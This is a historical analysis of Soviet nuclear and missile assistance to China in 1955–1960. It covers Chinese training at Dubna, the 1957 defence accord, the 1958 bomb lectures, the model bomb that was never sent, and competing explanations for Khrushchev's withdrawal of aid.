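China also sent people to study in the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1955 Qian Sanqiang led a study group of 39, including 13 Chinese students who were already there. Its members divided up the subjects they would need at Tuoli, among them reactors, accelerators, radiochemistry and isotope production. China's education ministry selected about 350 students in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe and moved them to nuclear science and engineering. In February 1956 Khrushchev offered to take more Chinese physics and chemistry students and to send teachers of nuclear energy to Chinese universities, according to Cui and Wang.

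The universities began training their own specialists at about the same time. Peking University set up a nuclear research laboratory in 1955, and Tsinghua opened a department of engineering physics in 1956. The Institute of Physics helped both.

The most advanced training took place at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, where more than 140 Chinese scientists had worked by 1965. They had access to an accelerator that reached 680 million electronvolts, at least 27 times the energy of the cyclotron at Tuoli. From 1958 they also had access to one that reached 10 billion electronvolts. Every member country was entitled to the institute's research results. China's 20 percent share of the institute's costs came to about 20 million yuan a year, according to Liu.

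Shen and Xia write that Dubna laid much of the theoretical and personnel foundation for China's weapons programme. Their claim is better supported for personnel than for theory. Dubna's accelerators were built to study elementary particles at energies far above those in a nuclear explosion, and the best-known Chinese results from the institute have no direct use in a bomb. But the Chinese scientists there gained practice in running large experiments, doing difficult calculations and criticising one another's work. Zhou Guangzhao, a young theorist, praised Dubna's "frequently unrestrained discussions and debates" in the Chinese party newspaper in April 1957. Such praise was politically convenient at the height of the alliance, but his later work at the institute suggests that he meant it.

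### Did 60 physicists become 6,000?

Shen and Xia write that the Beijing institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left two and a half years later. Other figures make a hundredfold increase very unlikely.

| Date | Number | People counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1952 | More than 90 | Research staff | Liu |
| End of 1956 | 377 | Research and technical staff | Chen |
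| May 1957 | About 60 | Nuclear physicists | Shen and Xia |
| November 1959 | 6,000 | Nuclear physicists | Shen and Xia |
| First half of 1960 | 1,884 | Scientific and technical staff with higher education | Chen |

If 6,000 people worked at the institute in late 1959, fewer than a third had a higher education, and those included chemists and engineers as well as physicists. The first number most likely covers physicists, and the second covers everyone on the payroll, including workers and administrators. The institute later shed almost 2,000 people during the famine years, which also suggests a total staff of several thousand. Chen's figures suggest that the scientific and technical staff grew about fivefold in three and a half years.

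A dozen Soviet specialists can't have been responsible for most of the fivefold increase. In August 1956 the Chinese leadership transferred officials and workers from other fields to nuclear construction, and the Academy of Sciences sent scientists and workers that autumn and winter. Returning students and Chinese graduates filled many of the other posts. The institute also expanded rapidly during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's 1958–1960 campaign to speed up China's development, when officials encouraged the whole country to take up atomic research.

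Between 1959 and July 1965 the institute sent 914 scientific and technical staff to other organisations, 28 of them senior researchers or chief engineers. It also trained 1,706 people for the institutes and factories of the Second Ministry. Song Renqiong, who had been the minister in charge, compared the institute to an old hen raising chicks. Soviet teachers had trained some of the first instructors, who could go on teaching others after 1960.

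### What the bomb scientists learned from Soviet teachers

China had most to learn about reactors, because nobody there had built or run one. In other fields the Institute of Physics already had some experience. By 1955 its staff could make small accelerators and several kinds of particle detector. They had opened a cosmic-ray station in the mountains of Yunnan and were working on purifying uranium. Some of this knowledge came from the West. Zhao Zhongyao, who led the work on accelerators, had brought equipment back from the United States. Scientists returning from Britain around 1949 brought technical knowledge and production experience, according to Liu and Sun's *Sino-British Scientific Interactions and the Early Development of China's Nuclear Industry*.

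Peng Huanwu and his younger colleague Huang Zuqia went to the Soviet Union with Qian's group in 1955 to study reactor theory. When they returned, they taught a course that produced China's first generation of reactor theorists. Much of this theory also applies to bombs, because both require calculating how neutrons travel and multiply. If each fission causes *k* further fissions, one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* generations. A reactor operator holds *k* at 1 to keep the power steady, but a bomb needs a much higher value. With *k* at 2, a single fission would lead to about a million in the twentieth generation. Bomb designers also have to calculate how explosives compress the metal and how quickly it then flies apart, which reactor theory does not cover.

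Peng joined the Ninth Institute in April 1961 to lead its theoretical work, and Huang followed at the end of the year. Peng had learned some of what he knew about reactors from Soviet teachers, but he was an accomplished theorist long before he met them. He had worked on solids, quantum fields and mesons in Europe, and had led the Beijing institute's theory group since its early years. He and Qian had also agreed to work on atomic energy and atomic weapons in China before the Soviet Union offered any help. They made the agreement when Peng visited Qian in France in 1947, shortly before Peng returned home.

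Wang Ganchang, who worked at Dubna from 1956, had less to learn there. He was nearly 50 when he arrived and had already studied radioactivity in Berlin and cosmic rays in China. At Dubna he could use a far more powerful accelerator, and in 1960 his group announced the discovery of a new particle, the anti-sigma-minus hyperon. He returned to China, gave up particle physics and took charge of the Ninth Institute's experiments with explosives. He had not been trained for that work in Berlin or Dubna, but he knew how to run a large group and design experiments in an unfamiliar field.

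Dubna probably did more for Zhou Guangzhao, who went there early in his career and became known for his work on the weak nuclear force. In November 1960, Qian told some of the Chinese scientists about the bomb project at a meeting at Dubna, and Zhou was among those who volunteered to return to China. He became first deputy head of the Ninth Institute's theory section. Deng Jiaxian, who headed the section, had earned his doctorate in the United States.

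## What weapons help was promised in 1957, and what arrived?

In the 1957 accord, the Soviet Union promised to help China with nearly everything it needed to build atomic bombs and the missiles to carry them. China received much of the equipment for enriching uranium, several kinds of missile and a course of lectures on bomb design, but it never received the promised model bomb.

### The terms of the accord

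The negotiations were quick and friendly. The Chinese delegation reached Moscow on 7 September 1957, and two days later the two sides started work in five groups, on military affairs, atomic energy, missiles, aircraft and radio. According to Shen (2004), Mikhail Pervukhin, the head of the Soviet delegation, told the Chinese that some of the products they wanted were out of date and suggested newer ones. The Soviet side had a draft agreement ready by 14 September. Pervukhin said the Soviet Union had never offered such an agreement before.

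The final text had five chapters and 22 articles. The Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete nuclear industry and develop and produce an atomic bomb. It would hand over a model bomb with drawings and technical data, sell China equipment for enriching uranium, and supply enough uranium hexafluoride to start up the enrichment plant. It would also help design a test site and train its staff. It would deliver coastal missiles for two companies of troops by April 1959, and samples of other missiles, with technical data, by the end of 1961. Soviet specialists would help China copy these samples.

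The accord changed China's plans for making fissile material. In January 1957 Nie and Song Renqiong had proposed putting off the enrichment plant until after the second five-year plan, which ended in 1962, because Moscow was not answering Chinese requests and money was short. They would still have gone ahead with a reactor and a chemical plant for plutonium. With Soviet equipment on offer, China could start years earlier on the enrichment plant, which supplied the uranium for its first bomb.

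The 1957 accord left the size of many plants and the delivery dates open. The additional agreement of 29 September 1958 set the size of each project and gave approximate delivery dates for designs and equipment, mostly in 1959 and 1960. Since May 1958, China had already begun work on uranium mines and a mill in the south, a fuel plant at Baotou, the Lanzhou plant, a nuclear complex at Jiuquan, a weapons research base and a test site. Soviet specialists drew up the preliminary designs and the main industrial processes, and the Chinese did the auxiliary design and construction.

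Moscow turned down one important request in the 1957 talks, for technical material on nuclear-powered submarines. Pantsov and Pivovarov write that China asked for help with such submarines in November 1957 and that Moscow promised future help. Both accounts may be right, since the Soviet Union could have refused to release documents in October and made a looser promise a month later.

### What China received

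The table lists the main promises in the accord and the related agreements on the nuclear industry, plus one promise for which the only source is a Chinese book.

| Promised | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model bomb, drawings and technical data | Soviet staff loaded them into sealed railway wagons, but no order came to send them. | Withheld |
| Help in developing the bomb | Soviet designers lectured in China in 1958, within limits set in Moscow. | Partly delivered |
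| Equipment for enriching uranium | China received gaseous diffusion machines and an electromagnetic separator. | Largely delivered |
| Uranium hexafluoride to start the enrichment plant | Shen and Xia record the promise but no delivery. | Apparently withheld |
| Help with plutonium production | Builders had just poured concrete for the reactor's foundations when aid ended. The reprocessing plant was still awaiting a decision. | Barely begun |
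| Help with a nuclear test site | Chinese specialists visited the Soviet site, and two Soviet instructors came to China. | Partly delivered |
| Coastal missiles for two companies | Shen's two accounts differ on whether they arrived by April 1959. | Unclear |
| Other sample missiles and technical data | R-2 and surface-to-air missiles arrived. Khrushchev held back data on the newer R-12. | Partly delivered |
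| Sample of a boosted "layer-cake" bomb (reported) | A Chinese team later had an incomplete Soviet model of the design. | No sample known to have arrived |

The official Chinese history quoted by Ichikawa describes the Lanzhou plant as "basically completed" when Soviet support ended. The history does not mention the electromagnetic separator, which uses magnets to sort charged uranium atoms by weight. Evgeny Negin and Yuri Smirnov, the main Soviet witnesses, say that the separator had 250 tons of electromagnets and that Soviet staff removed it from a Moscow institute for China. Ichikawa finds their account of the diffusion machines credible, partly because a photograph in the Chinese history shows a device very similar to the Soviet model.

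It is unclear whether the coastal missiles arrived, because two accounts differ. In their English paper, Shen and Xia write that the Soviet Union "delivered" them before April 1959. Shen's Chinese article lists the same item among the promises in the accord, with April 1959 as the deadline. The English paper may therefore describe a promised delivery as a completed one.

Soviet help with the test site continued after relations had begun to worsen. Khrushchev visited Beijing in the summer of 1958 and afterwards approved a request for Chinese nuclear specialists to see the Soviet test site, where the Soviets showed them an atomic bomb. The Soviet defence ministry also sent two specialists from one of its institutes to teach in China.

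Many of the factories were unfinished when the specialists left. Across all the agreements, the Soviet Union had promised help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, and only nine were complete by September 1960. The mechanical designs were finished or nearly finished for 16 of the 30, and the supply of equipment was finished or nearly finished for 13.

### Missiles

China's missile negotiators wanted much more than they got. *Protocol No. 1 of the Joint Meeting of the Delegations* (1957) records a meeting in Moscow on 11 September, at which Wang Yi of the Chinese general staff asked for a missile that could carry an atomic charge 1,000 kilometres, so that China could reach Japan and the Philippines. The missile on offer, the R-2, had a range of about 600 kilometres, and the Chinese did not think it met their need for an atomic weapon. Wang asked that, if Moscow could not help develop the longer-range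 missile, it supply one that was close to ready, along with the equipment and specialists to finish it. The Soviet chairman, Domrachev, replied that a higher commission would have to decide.

China had few people who could have developed such a missile without outside help. Its missile institute had 541 staff, about 400 of whom had left university that year or the year before. The institute's head, Qian Xuesen, was an exception. He had earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

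The R-2 was an improved version of the German V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired it. A train carrying two R-2s for training reached the Chinese border at Manzhouli on 20 December 1957. It also brought 102 Soviet officers and soldiers and 45 pieces of equipment for testing, aiming, moving and fuelling the missiles. The Wilson Center dates the shipment to January 1958, which is when the training began.

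The course opened on 11 January with 533 trainees and another 150 on probation, in 23 groups. Each man learned from the Soviet soldier who did the same job. After three months the Chinese ran the training themselves. Shen and Xia write that 1,357 men had qualified by 24 July, apparently meaning 1958, but Shen's Chinese article gives the year as 1959. The later date fits better, because the first intake had only 683 people, so the total must include later intakes. Qian told the soldiers that the R-2 was not advanced but would serve as "a teaching tool" and save them wasted effort.

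The surface-to-air missiles China received were much more modern. Four sets of the SA-2, which had entered Soviet service the year before, reached Beijing in late November 1958. The air force got two, the missile institute got one to copy, and a test base got the fourth. Ninety-five Soviet specialists came with them, and the air force found 53 Russian-language interpreters for the lessons. The 464 trainees passed their live firing tests in April 1959. On 7 October that year, one of the new battalions shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft over Beijing. According to Shen, this was the first time a surface-to-air missile had brought down an enemy aircraft.

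In the autumn of 1958, during a quarrel over a captured American missile, Khrushchev refused to give China data on the R-12, a modern missile that could reach Japan with its range of about 2,000 kilometres. He later decided that China could have a sample after all, but Shen and Xia do not report that one arrived.

### The bomb lectures of 1958

Negin, Nikolay Maslov and Victor Gavrilov, three designers from the secret Soviet weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, came to China to explain how an atomic bomb works. Ichikawa dates their mission from 18 June to 2 August 1958. Before the trip, Nikolay Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry, told them that the Chinese wanted to make a bomb and that they should explain how.

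The designers were under orders to discuss only the atomic bomb that the Soviet Union had tested in 1951, and each could lecture only on the part he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders had rejected a proposal to share anything more advanced. By 1958 the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. The 1951 design was still an improvement on the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, which followed American drawings and which the designers considered obsolete.

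Gavrilov covered the general physics of the explosion and its blast wave. Negin explained the design and principles of the explosive charge. Maslov dealt with the bomb's casing and automatic equipment. They had brought no documents, because under the agreement those would come later, so at first they drew diagrams on a blackboard. The Chinese specialists then said their notes might be incomplete or contain misunderstandings, and the Soviet designers copied out much of the material for them.

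Most accounts of the lectures come from the Soviet side. The designers later recalled that the Chinese had got everything they wanted, within the limits set by Moscow and the lecturers' own knowledge. Negin and Smirnov wrote that the mission had done "almost everything" before it went home, but their admission that some mysteries remained for the Chinese partly supports the Chinese complaint. The Chinese had learned how one particular bomb worked, but they had written down part of the explanation by hand, and the official drawings that could have settled any doubts never came.

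The lectures could not replace the model bomb, for which China had made special arrangements. The Second Ministry founded the Ninth Institute in 1958 to receive and study the Soviet data, according to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024). Without a model and a full set of drawings, the institute's staff could not check dimensions and materials against the lecturers' explanations, and had to work from the notes and their own calculations.

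### Did Moscow also promise a "layer-cake" bomb?

Zhang reports that the accord also entitled China to a sample of a "layer-cake" bomb, a boosted atomic bomb that uses nuclear fusion to increase its power. The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1953. Zhang's source is a 2017 book edited by Liu Xiyao, a former deputy minister of the Second Ministry. Shen and Xia do not mention this promise in their summary of the accord.

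The claim that Moscow had already promised China a weapon from 1953 is hard to reconcile with its later instructions to Negin's team, which barred the designers from discussing anything newer than the 1951 bomb. But in 1958 Soviet experts helped design a production line at Baotou for fusion fuel, which according to Zhang was for a boosted bomb. The accord may have contained a promise that the atomic ministry later interpreted very narrowly, or the people who remembered it may have confused help in making the fuel with a sample bomb.

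Some information about the design reached China. In 1963 Peng Huanwu's group at the Ninth Institute began work on the hydrogen bomb from a Soviet layer-cake model that lacked some data. Zhang does not know how Peng obtained the model, but suggests the 1957 accord and the work at Baotou as possible routes.

Soviet experts gave China very little help with the hydrogen bomb. Liu Jie, who had taken part in the 1957 negotiations and later became head of the Second Ministry, asked the leader of a visiting Soviet team how a hydrogen bomb's principle and structure differed from those of an atomic bomb. None of the answers satisfied him, and he concluded that Moscow would not share the technology and that China would have to start its own research early.

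### How many Soviet specialists came?

Estimates range from 111 to more than 1,000, mostly because they count different people over different periods.

Yuan Chenglong, a former vice-minister of the Second Ministry, recalled that more than 1,000 Soviet specialists had worked there. In Shen's Chinese version of the quotation, they came "one after another", so Yuan was counting everyone who served over several years. A Russian estimate is that 640 helped the nuclear programme. This also seems to cover the whole period, but it may leave out short visits or support staff. The Russian figure may come from records and Yuan's from memory, but neither comes with a list that would settle the difference.

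The Soviet Union sent 111 nuclear experts and 43 geologists to China in 1958 alone, when construction was speeding up. That total of 154 arrivals is compatible with several hundred for the whole programme, but it does not show how many were in China at any one time.

The literature gives 233 as the size of two different groups of Soviet experts. Shen and Xia use it for those who came between July 1955 and the end of 1959 to help design and build nuclear plants. Shen's earlier article, like Cui and Wang, uses it for the nuclear industry specialists who went home in the summer of 1960. The two groups are unlikely to have been exactly the same size. The figure more likely refers to the 1960 departures, because if it were the total for the earlier period, arrivals in 1958 alone would account for two-thirds of it.

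None of these figures seems to include the soldiers who taught the Chinese to use missiles. Together, the R-2 and SA-2 courses brought almost 200 Soviet instructors and troops to China. They were under the armed forces and stayed for months, while some of the scientists stayed for years.

### What the specialists could say

Soviet specialists often did not know what they were allowed to tell the Chinese. A 1957 report to the Soviet Central Committee described several advisers who had gone to China as teachers without any instructions on this. Fearing punishment for giving away secrets, they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in the newspapers.

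Vorobyev, who led the Soviet team at the Institute of Atomic Energy, had to keep the Soviet nuclear submarine programme secret, but found this hard to do while answering his Chinese colleagues' questions honestly. Meng Gefei remembered a conversation on the subject that was a strain for both of them.

In doubtful cases the specialists had to ask Moscow. In the autumn of 1959, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin ordered Aleksandr Savelyev, a missile officer, to lecture only on equipment that China already had and to reveal nothing else he knew. If Savelyev was unsure, he could use a secure line at the Soviet embassy, and in special cases he could contact Nedelin himself. Savelyev later disagreed with the head of the Soviet military experts about whether he could go beyond short-range missiles. Nedelin told Savelyev to make no suggestions on the subject and promised to protect him from any consequences.

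Nie, describing the same system from the Chinese side, wrote that Soviet officials generally kept to the agreements until the middle of 1958. The people doing the work were eager to help, but their superiors never let them go beyond what was agreed. After that, he said, Soviet officials looked for excuses to delay even what the two sides had settled. They referred important questions to the two governments, and when Beijing raised them formally, Moscow did not answer. They refused to deliver equipment early, and where an agreement gave no details, they insisted on its exact words.

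Shen finds the Soviet reservations understandable and points out that China also kept secrets from foreigners. A Soviet report of December 1959 complained that scientists at an institute of mechanics in Beijing had tried to get secret information from a visiting academician, Yu. N. Rabotnov, but had not let him see most of their laboratories.

### Khrushchev's claim and Nie's complaint

Khrushchev said in his memoirs that the Soviet Union had given the Chinese "almost everything they asked for" and had kept no secrets from them. In October 1964, days before the Chinese test, he had told a Japanese visitor that Chinese scientists had seen secret Soviet work and received equipment for producing nuclear fuel. The claim about the equipment was true. But the memoirs also describe his decision to withhold the model bomb, so he can't have literally believed that he had kept nothing back.

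Nie thought Moscow had meant from the start to keep China well behind. He complained that it wanted China to copy third-rate equipment, some of it already out of production, while keeping the newest models for itself. The R-2 and the 1951 bomb fit his description, but the SA-2 and Pervukhin's advice to ask for newer products do not. An old design could also be the right one for beginners, as Qian said of the R-2. Nie's complaint is most convincing for the weapons that mattered most to China, the bomb and a missile that could carry it to Japan.

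Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, two scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology, examined the transfers technology by technology in 2009. In the passages quoted by Shen and Xia, they call Khrushchev's view political and say it does not reflect expert knowledge of what making a bomb involves. They judged that the Soviet Union transferred advanced technology for the research reactor, but not for the gaseous diffusion plant or the membranes inside it. They also found that China had to solve many of the problems at its nuclear fuel plant on its own, from designing the plant to installing equipment. Cui and Wang, who draw on this study, write that Soviet technology covered every step in making a bomb but lacked the basic details and equipment needed for a complete working product.

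Their finding on the diffusion plant seems to conflict with the evidence that China received diffusion machines. The most likely explanation is that Moscow supplied the machines but not the knowledge to make their most difficult parts. China could install them but would have had trouble replacing a worn-out membrane or building a second plant.

Some of what China lacked in 1960 was missing because the aid had stopped early, rather than because Moscow had meant to withhold it. The sample missiles were not due until the end of 1961, many of the factories were still on schedule for 1960, and the documents for the bomb lectures were to follow later. Moscow's refusal to share submarine technology in 1957 and its order to keep to the 1951 bomb are better evidence that it meant to hold China back, because both date from when the alliance was still working well.

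## Why did Moscow withdraw its help, and what did that gain it?

Moscow withheld the model bomb a year before it called its specialists home. The alliance had already begun to deteriorate in the spring of 1958, when the two countries disagreed over a radio station.

### The radio station and the joint fleet

Submarines in the Pacific needed a powerful long-wave station to keep in touch with their commanders. On 18 April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed to his Chinese counterpart, Peng Dehuai, that the two countries build one together by 1962. Pantsov and Pivovarov put the cost at 110 million rubles, of which Moscow offered to pay 70 percent. Chinese officers had suggested such a station the previous November, so the Soviet side did not expect an objection.

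Mao wanted the station but refused Soviet investment in it. He decided that Soviet forces could use it as long as China paid for it and owned it. Peng wrote to Malinovsky twice that China would accept only a loan and technical help, and Moscow gave way.

The argument about a fleet was much angrier. On 28 June Zhou Enlai asked for Soviet help building warships, including submarines. Khrushchev had recently decided that missiles had made large surface ships obsolete, and he was interested in submarine bases on China's long coast. He sent his ambassador, Pavel Yudin, back from leave to explain this to Mao. On the night of 21 July Yudin told Mao that the Soviet Union proposed a joint fleet, shared equally and based in Chinese ports, instead of helping China build its own. Mao asked whether Moscow meant to set up another "cooperative" and said that the Soviet leaders were no different from Stalin.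 The meeting lasted until after one in the morning, and Mao called Yudin back later that day for another five hours.

Khrushchev later blamed Yudin for garbling the message. The Soviet records that Pantsov and Pivovarov found confirm only that the leadership wanted a general exchange of views on building up armies and navies. Nobody knows what Khrushchev told Yudin in private. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that he had underestimated Chinese national feeling.

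Neither quarrel interrupted the nuclear aid. Khrushchev flew to Beijing at the end of July to calm Mao, and on 29 September the two governments signed the additional agreement on China's nuclear industry.

### Jinmen and the Sidewinder

A few weeks after Khrushchev went home, Chinese artillery began shelling the island of Jinmen, as it had in 1954. Shen and Xia write that the attack caught Moscow off guard. Pantsov and Pivovarov report, however, that on 17 July Moscow had heard a rumour, through the American news agency UPI rather than from China, that the Chinese planned to attack Taiwan within a week. The Soviet foreign ministry wanted Yudin to warn the Chinese against it, but Khrushchev and Anastas Mikoyan, a senior colleague, chose not to burden Yudin with another message.

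Much of the world held Moscow partly responsible for what China did. During the crisis the Soviet government publicly promised twice to protect China with its own nuclear weapons. Khrushchev complained to Mao in person that the Soviet Union, though an ally, did not know what China would do the next day.

During the fighting, Taiwanese aircraft fired several American Sidewinders, new air-to-air missiles that home in on engine heat, and one landed near Wenzhou without exploding. Soviet advisers told Moscow about it. Soviet engineers badly wanted to examine the missile, but when Moscow asked for it, the Chinese did not answer at first and then said they were still studying it themselves. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew his offer of data on the R-12 missile. The Sidewinder reached the Soviet Union some months later, incorrectly reassembled and without its heat sensor. The Soviets suspected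 that the Chinese had either lost the sensor or kept it.

### The model bomb in its railcars

In April 1958 Khrushchev still meant to deliver the model bomb. He wrote to Zhou on the 24th that he had given the job to a Soviet foreign-aid commission, which would do it quickly. After the Jinmen crisis he discussed it with Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear industry. According to his son Sergei, Khrushchev decided that China could have a sample R-12 after all but he would have to reconsider the model bomb. If relations did not improve, he thought, the Chinese should master atomic technology "the later the better".

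The Chinese did not hear this. Soviet officials first asked them to build a special storeroom for the model, then judged the finished room insecure, and approved it only after the Chinese added much stricter precautions. In October 1958, Moscow answered a Chinese inquiry by saying that the model and the technical materials would arrive.

Shen and Xia treat the storeroom as a pretext for delay after the crisis. But the Chinese could hardly have built a room, failed an inspection and improved the room in the few weeks between the start of the shelling and the October reply. Either some inspections came after that reply, or the earliest requests were ordinary security measures that predated the crisis.

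The railcars are better evidence of stalling. Soviet staff had loaded the model and its documents into two or three of them, which were guarded day and night for about half a year while nobody ordered them sent or unloaded. Both the Chinese and the Soviet specialists in China kept asking. In 1959 Slavsky's deputy, Aleksandr Churin, telephoned the party's Central Committee to demand a decision. Khrushchev called a special meeting, which decided against sending the model.

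### The letter of 20 June 1959

The Soviet Central Committee approved a letter to the Chinese leadership just as a Chinese delegation was about to leave for Moscow. An embassy counsellor handed it to Zhou on 26 June. The English text, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), is mostly about the Geneva talks between Soviet, American and British negotiators on a nuclear test ban.

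The Soviet leaders wrote that they had settled most articles of a treaty and that a summit meeting would soon take up the rest. They warned that if Western governments learned Moscow was giving China a sample bomb and design data, they might "seriously wreck" these efforts. The Soviet leaders did not mention the 1957 accord and wrote as though the Chinese minister responsible for the nuclear industry had only just asked for the sample, which they had promised him twenty months before.

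They also argued that China would not need the full set of weapons data until it could produce fissile material. Soviet experts in China thought that would take at least two more years, because the country still had to dig mines and build an industry. In the meantime, Soviet experts would concentrate on helping with the nuclear industry, including the production of fissile material.

The estimate was reasonable, and even optimistic, since China did not make its first highly enriched uranium until four and a half years later. But the data would have been useful before then, because the Chinese designed their bomb while the factories were being built. A team that waited for the uranium before starting would have finished years later. The Chinese wanted a complete Soviet model early because it would have shortened the design work.

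The Soviet leaders offered to return to the matter after two years, but they did not promise to deliver anything. They wrote only that it would then be possible to decide "how we should jointly act". They added that if the powers signed a permanent test ban, a Chinese nuclear test would give the West grounds for abandoning it. Under such a ban, Moscow would want China not to test at all and would have little reason to hand over a bomb. In effect, China could hope for the model only if Soviet efforts to secure a ban failed. To make up for this, the Soviet leaders repeated that their own nuclear weapons would protect every socialist country. Khrushchev had given Mao the same assurance in 1954, when he tried to dissuade Mao from seeking a Chinese bomb.

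Even so, the letter left China with the most valuable part of the aid. Chinese physicists could design a bomb without a model, though more slowly. It would have been much harder for China to build an enrichment plant without Soviet machines and the engineers to install them, and the Soviet leaders had just offered more help with that work.

### From a warning to the recall

Shen and Xia conclude that Moscow at first meant only to give a warning, not to cut off military aid. They point to an agreement of 2 February 1959, signed while Khrushchev was still angry about the Sidewinder, to sell China five types of warship, two types of missile and the designs for 51 kinds of equipment, such as radar and sonar, with permission to manufacture them. It came four months before the letter, so it shows only that the quarrels of 1958 had not ended military cooperation. There is stronger evidence from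 after the letter, when Khrushchev personally signed an order sending six defence specialists to Chinese institutes in September 1959, for one or two years, to train people in subjects that included multi-stage rockets and missile guidance computers.

China began planning for the absence of Soviet specialists a year before they left, without waiting to see what Moscow would do next. In July 1959 Zhou told the heads of the Second Ministry to start from the beginning on their own and to plan on eight years for the bomb. In November Nie Rongzhen advised the leadership to rely mainly on Chinese efforts for the special materials the new weapons needed, and to treat foreign aid as secondary.

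Relations got worse in October 1959, when the leaders of the two countries argued heatedly. Besides the Taiwan Strait, they now disagreed about China's border dispute with India and about the Great Leap Forward, which the Wilson Center lists among the policies Mao pursued against Soviet advice. In February 1960, the Chinese embassy in Moscow reported that Soviet officials were ignoring, delaying or refusing every request connected with nuclear weapons. That spring, members of a Soviet trade delegation hinted to the Chinese minister Li Qiang that the Soviet Union ought to supply the model bomb under the agreement, but that someone, meaning Khrushchev, disagreed.

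The rules for Soviet scientists became stricter at about the same time. On 25 February three department heads of the Central Committee, including Yuri Andropov, who would lead the Soviet Union two decades later, drafted a resolution on keeping state secrets in academic exchanges. The party leadership approved it on 16 March. It barred Soviet specialists abroad from letting foreign colleagues see secret material beyond what the agreements allowed. The specialists had worked under restrictions from the start, but the resolution made it riskier for a sympathetic engineer to share more than was permitted.

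Moscow began withdrawing its nuclear experts in June 1960, when it recalled all those at the Institute of Atomic Energy and stopped sending research equipment. On 6 July eight specialists at a Beijing institute that designed nuclear plants received orders to leave early. Two days later the five supervising equipment installation at the Lanzhou plant left China. By 23 August every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had left, and most of the factories were still unfinished. They took important blueprints with them, although some quietly left documents for their Chinese colleagues. That summer Moscow was also withdrawing its experts from the rest of the Chinese economy.

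### Why did Khrushchev change his mind?

Historians have offered four main reasons: Khrushchev feared that China would drag him into a war, he wanted to punish it, he was seeking a settlement with the West, and he no longer needed Mao. There is some evidence for all four, but they do not explain the same events equally well.

Roland Timerbaev, a Russian diplomat and historian of arms control, wrote that Khrushchev stopped helping with nuclear weapons because he feared the Chinese leaders would pull the Soviet Union into a conflict with the United States. Victor Gobarev suggested that Khrushchev also came to see a real possibility that Mao would turn the weapons on the Soviet Union itself. In November 1957 Mao told a conference in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would live in a socialist world. The speech shocked Khrushchev but did not slow the aid. He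 seems to have tolerated such talk until China shelled Jinmen and he had to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf.

Withholding the bomb was an odd way to address this fear, however. The alliance treaty still bound Moscow to defend China, and the Soviet leaders renewed their nuclear guarantee in the letter of June 1959. Without a bomb, China could provoke a crisis just as easily, as it had in 1958, and would then look to Soviet weapons for protection. Khrushchev could reasonably think that a China with its own bomb would be more dangerous still, but refusing the model only kept an existing risk from growing.

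Khrushchev's memoirs are the main source for the view that Moscow withdrew its help in retaliation. In them he linked the Sidewinder affair to his refusal to send the model bomb, and Shen and Xia accept the link. The affair explains the withdrawal of the R-12 data very well, since that followed at once. It explains the refusal of the model bomb less well, because Khrushchev soon relented on the R-12 but not on the bomb. He also let his negotiators sign the additional agreement about a month after the shelling began, when he could have ended the help if he had been bent on punishing China.

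Moscow gave the test-ban talks as its reason, and China later put this more harshly, calling the refusal a gift to President Eisenhower before Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Yet Moscow had pursued arms control and nuclear aid at the same time for years. On 20 September 1957, while a Chinese delegation was in Moscow negotiating for the bomb, the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers should not place their weapons at the disposal of other states. In his *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958), dated 4 April, Khrushchev urged China to support a test ban, and twenty days later he promised Zhou quick delivery of the model. He evidently saw no contradiction at the time between arms control and nuclear aid.

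By June 1959 the contradiction was harder to ignore. The three powers were negotiating and had a draft, so Moscow had more to lose from a leak. China had also become less helpful. According to Arkhipov's memoirs, Beijing did not reply when Moscow asked it in 1958 to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons. When Moscow asked in 1959 what China thought about the spread of such weapons, the Chinese answered curtly that they expected the Soviet Union to keep its agreements and supply the equipment for the "final products". The talks therefore help to explain the date of the refusal, but they can't explain the recall a year later. There was little détente left to protect by July 1960, because the Paris summit had collapsed over the American U-2 spy plane that Soviet forces shot down in May.

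Shen and Xia put most weight on Khrushchev's position at home. He had given the aid when he needed Mao's backing, and by 1958 he had beaten his rivals. This security let him go back on his word once he had a reason, but did not by itself make him do so. He added the premiership to his leadership of the party on 27 March 1958. Four weeks later, when he was as secure as he would ever be, he still told Zhou that the model was on its way.

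Khrushchev most likely withdrew the help because of the 1958 Jinmen crisis. Until then he had been hurrying the model bomb along, but afterwards he told Slavsky that he must think again. The quarrel over the Sidewinder missile hardened his mood, the Geneva test-ban talks gave him an argument he could put in writing, and he no longer had rivals strong enough to make Mao's displeasure dangerous. The recall of the nuclear experts needs less of a separate explanation, because Moscow was by then withdrawing experts of every kind.

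### Did Moscow throw away its leverage?

In his memoirs, Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, called the refusal to provide the model a "blunder". He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left the Soviet Union without any leverage.

The refusal came too late to stop the project, because China already had a trained staff and much of the machinery for enrichment. He was only half right about leverage, at least for 1959. After the letter, Moscow still had engineers at Lanzhou, equipment that China had ordered but not received, and a finished model bomb that China badly wanted. It gave up the first two in the summer of 1960, so his criticism fits the recall of the engineers better than the earlier refusal.

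Moscow also made poor use of its leverage. A supplier who withholds something as a warning has to tell the other side how to get it. The Soviet leaders set only one condition in the letter, that the attitude of the Western countries should become clear, and China could do nothing about that. They did not mention Jinmen, or ask China to consult them before the next crisis or to support the test ban. To China the letter looked like a broken promise, and the sensible response was to stop depending on Moscow.

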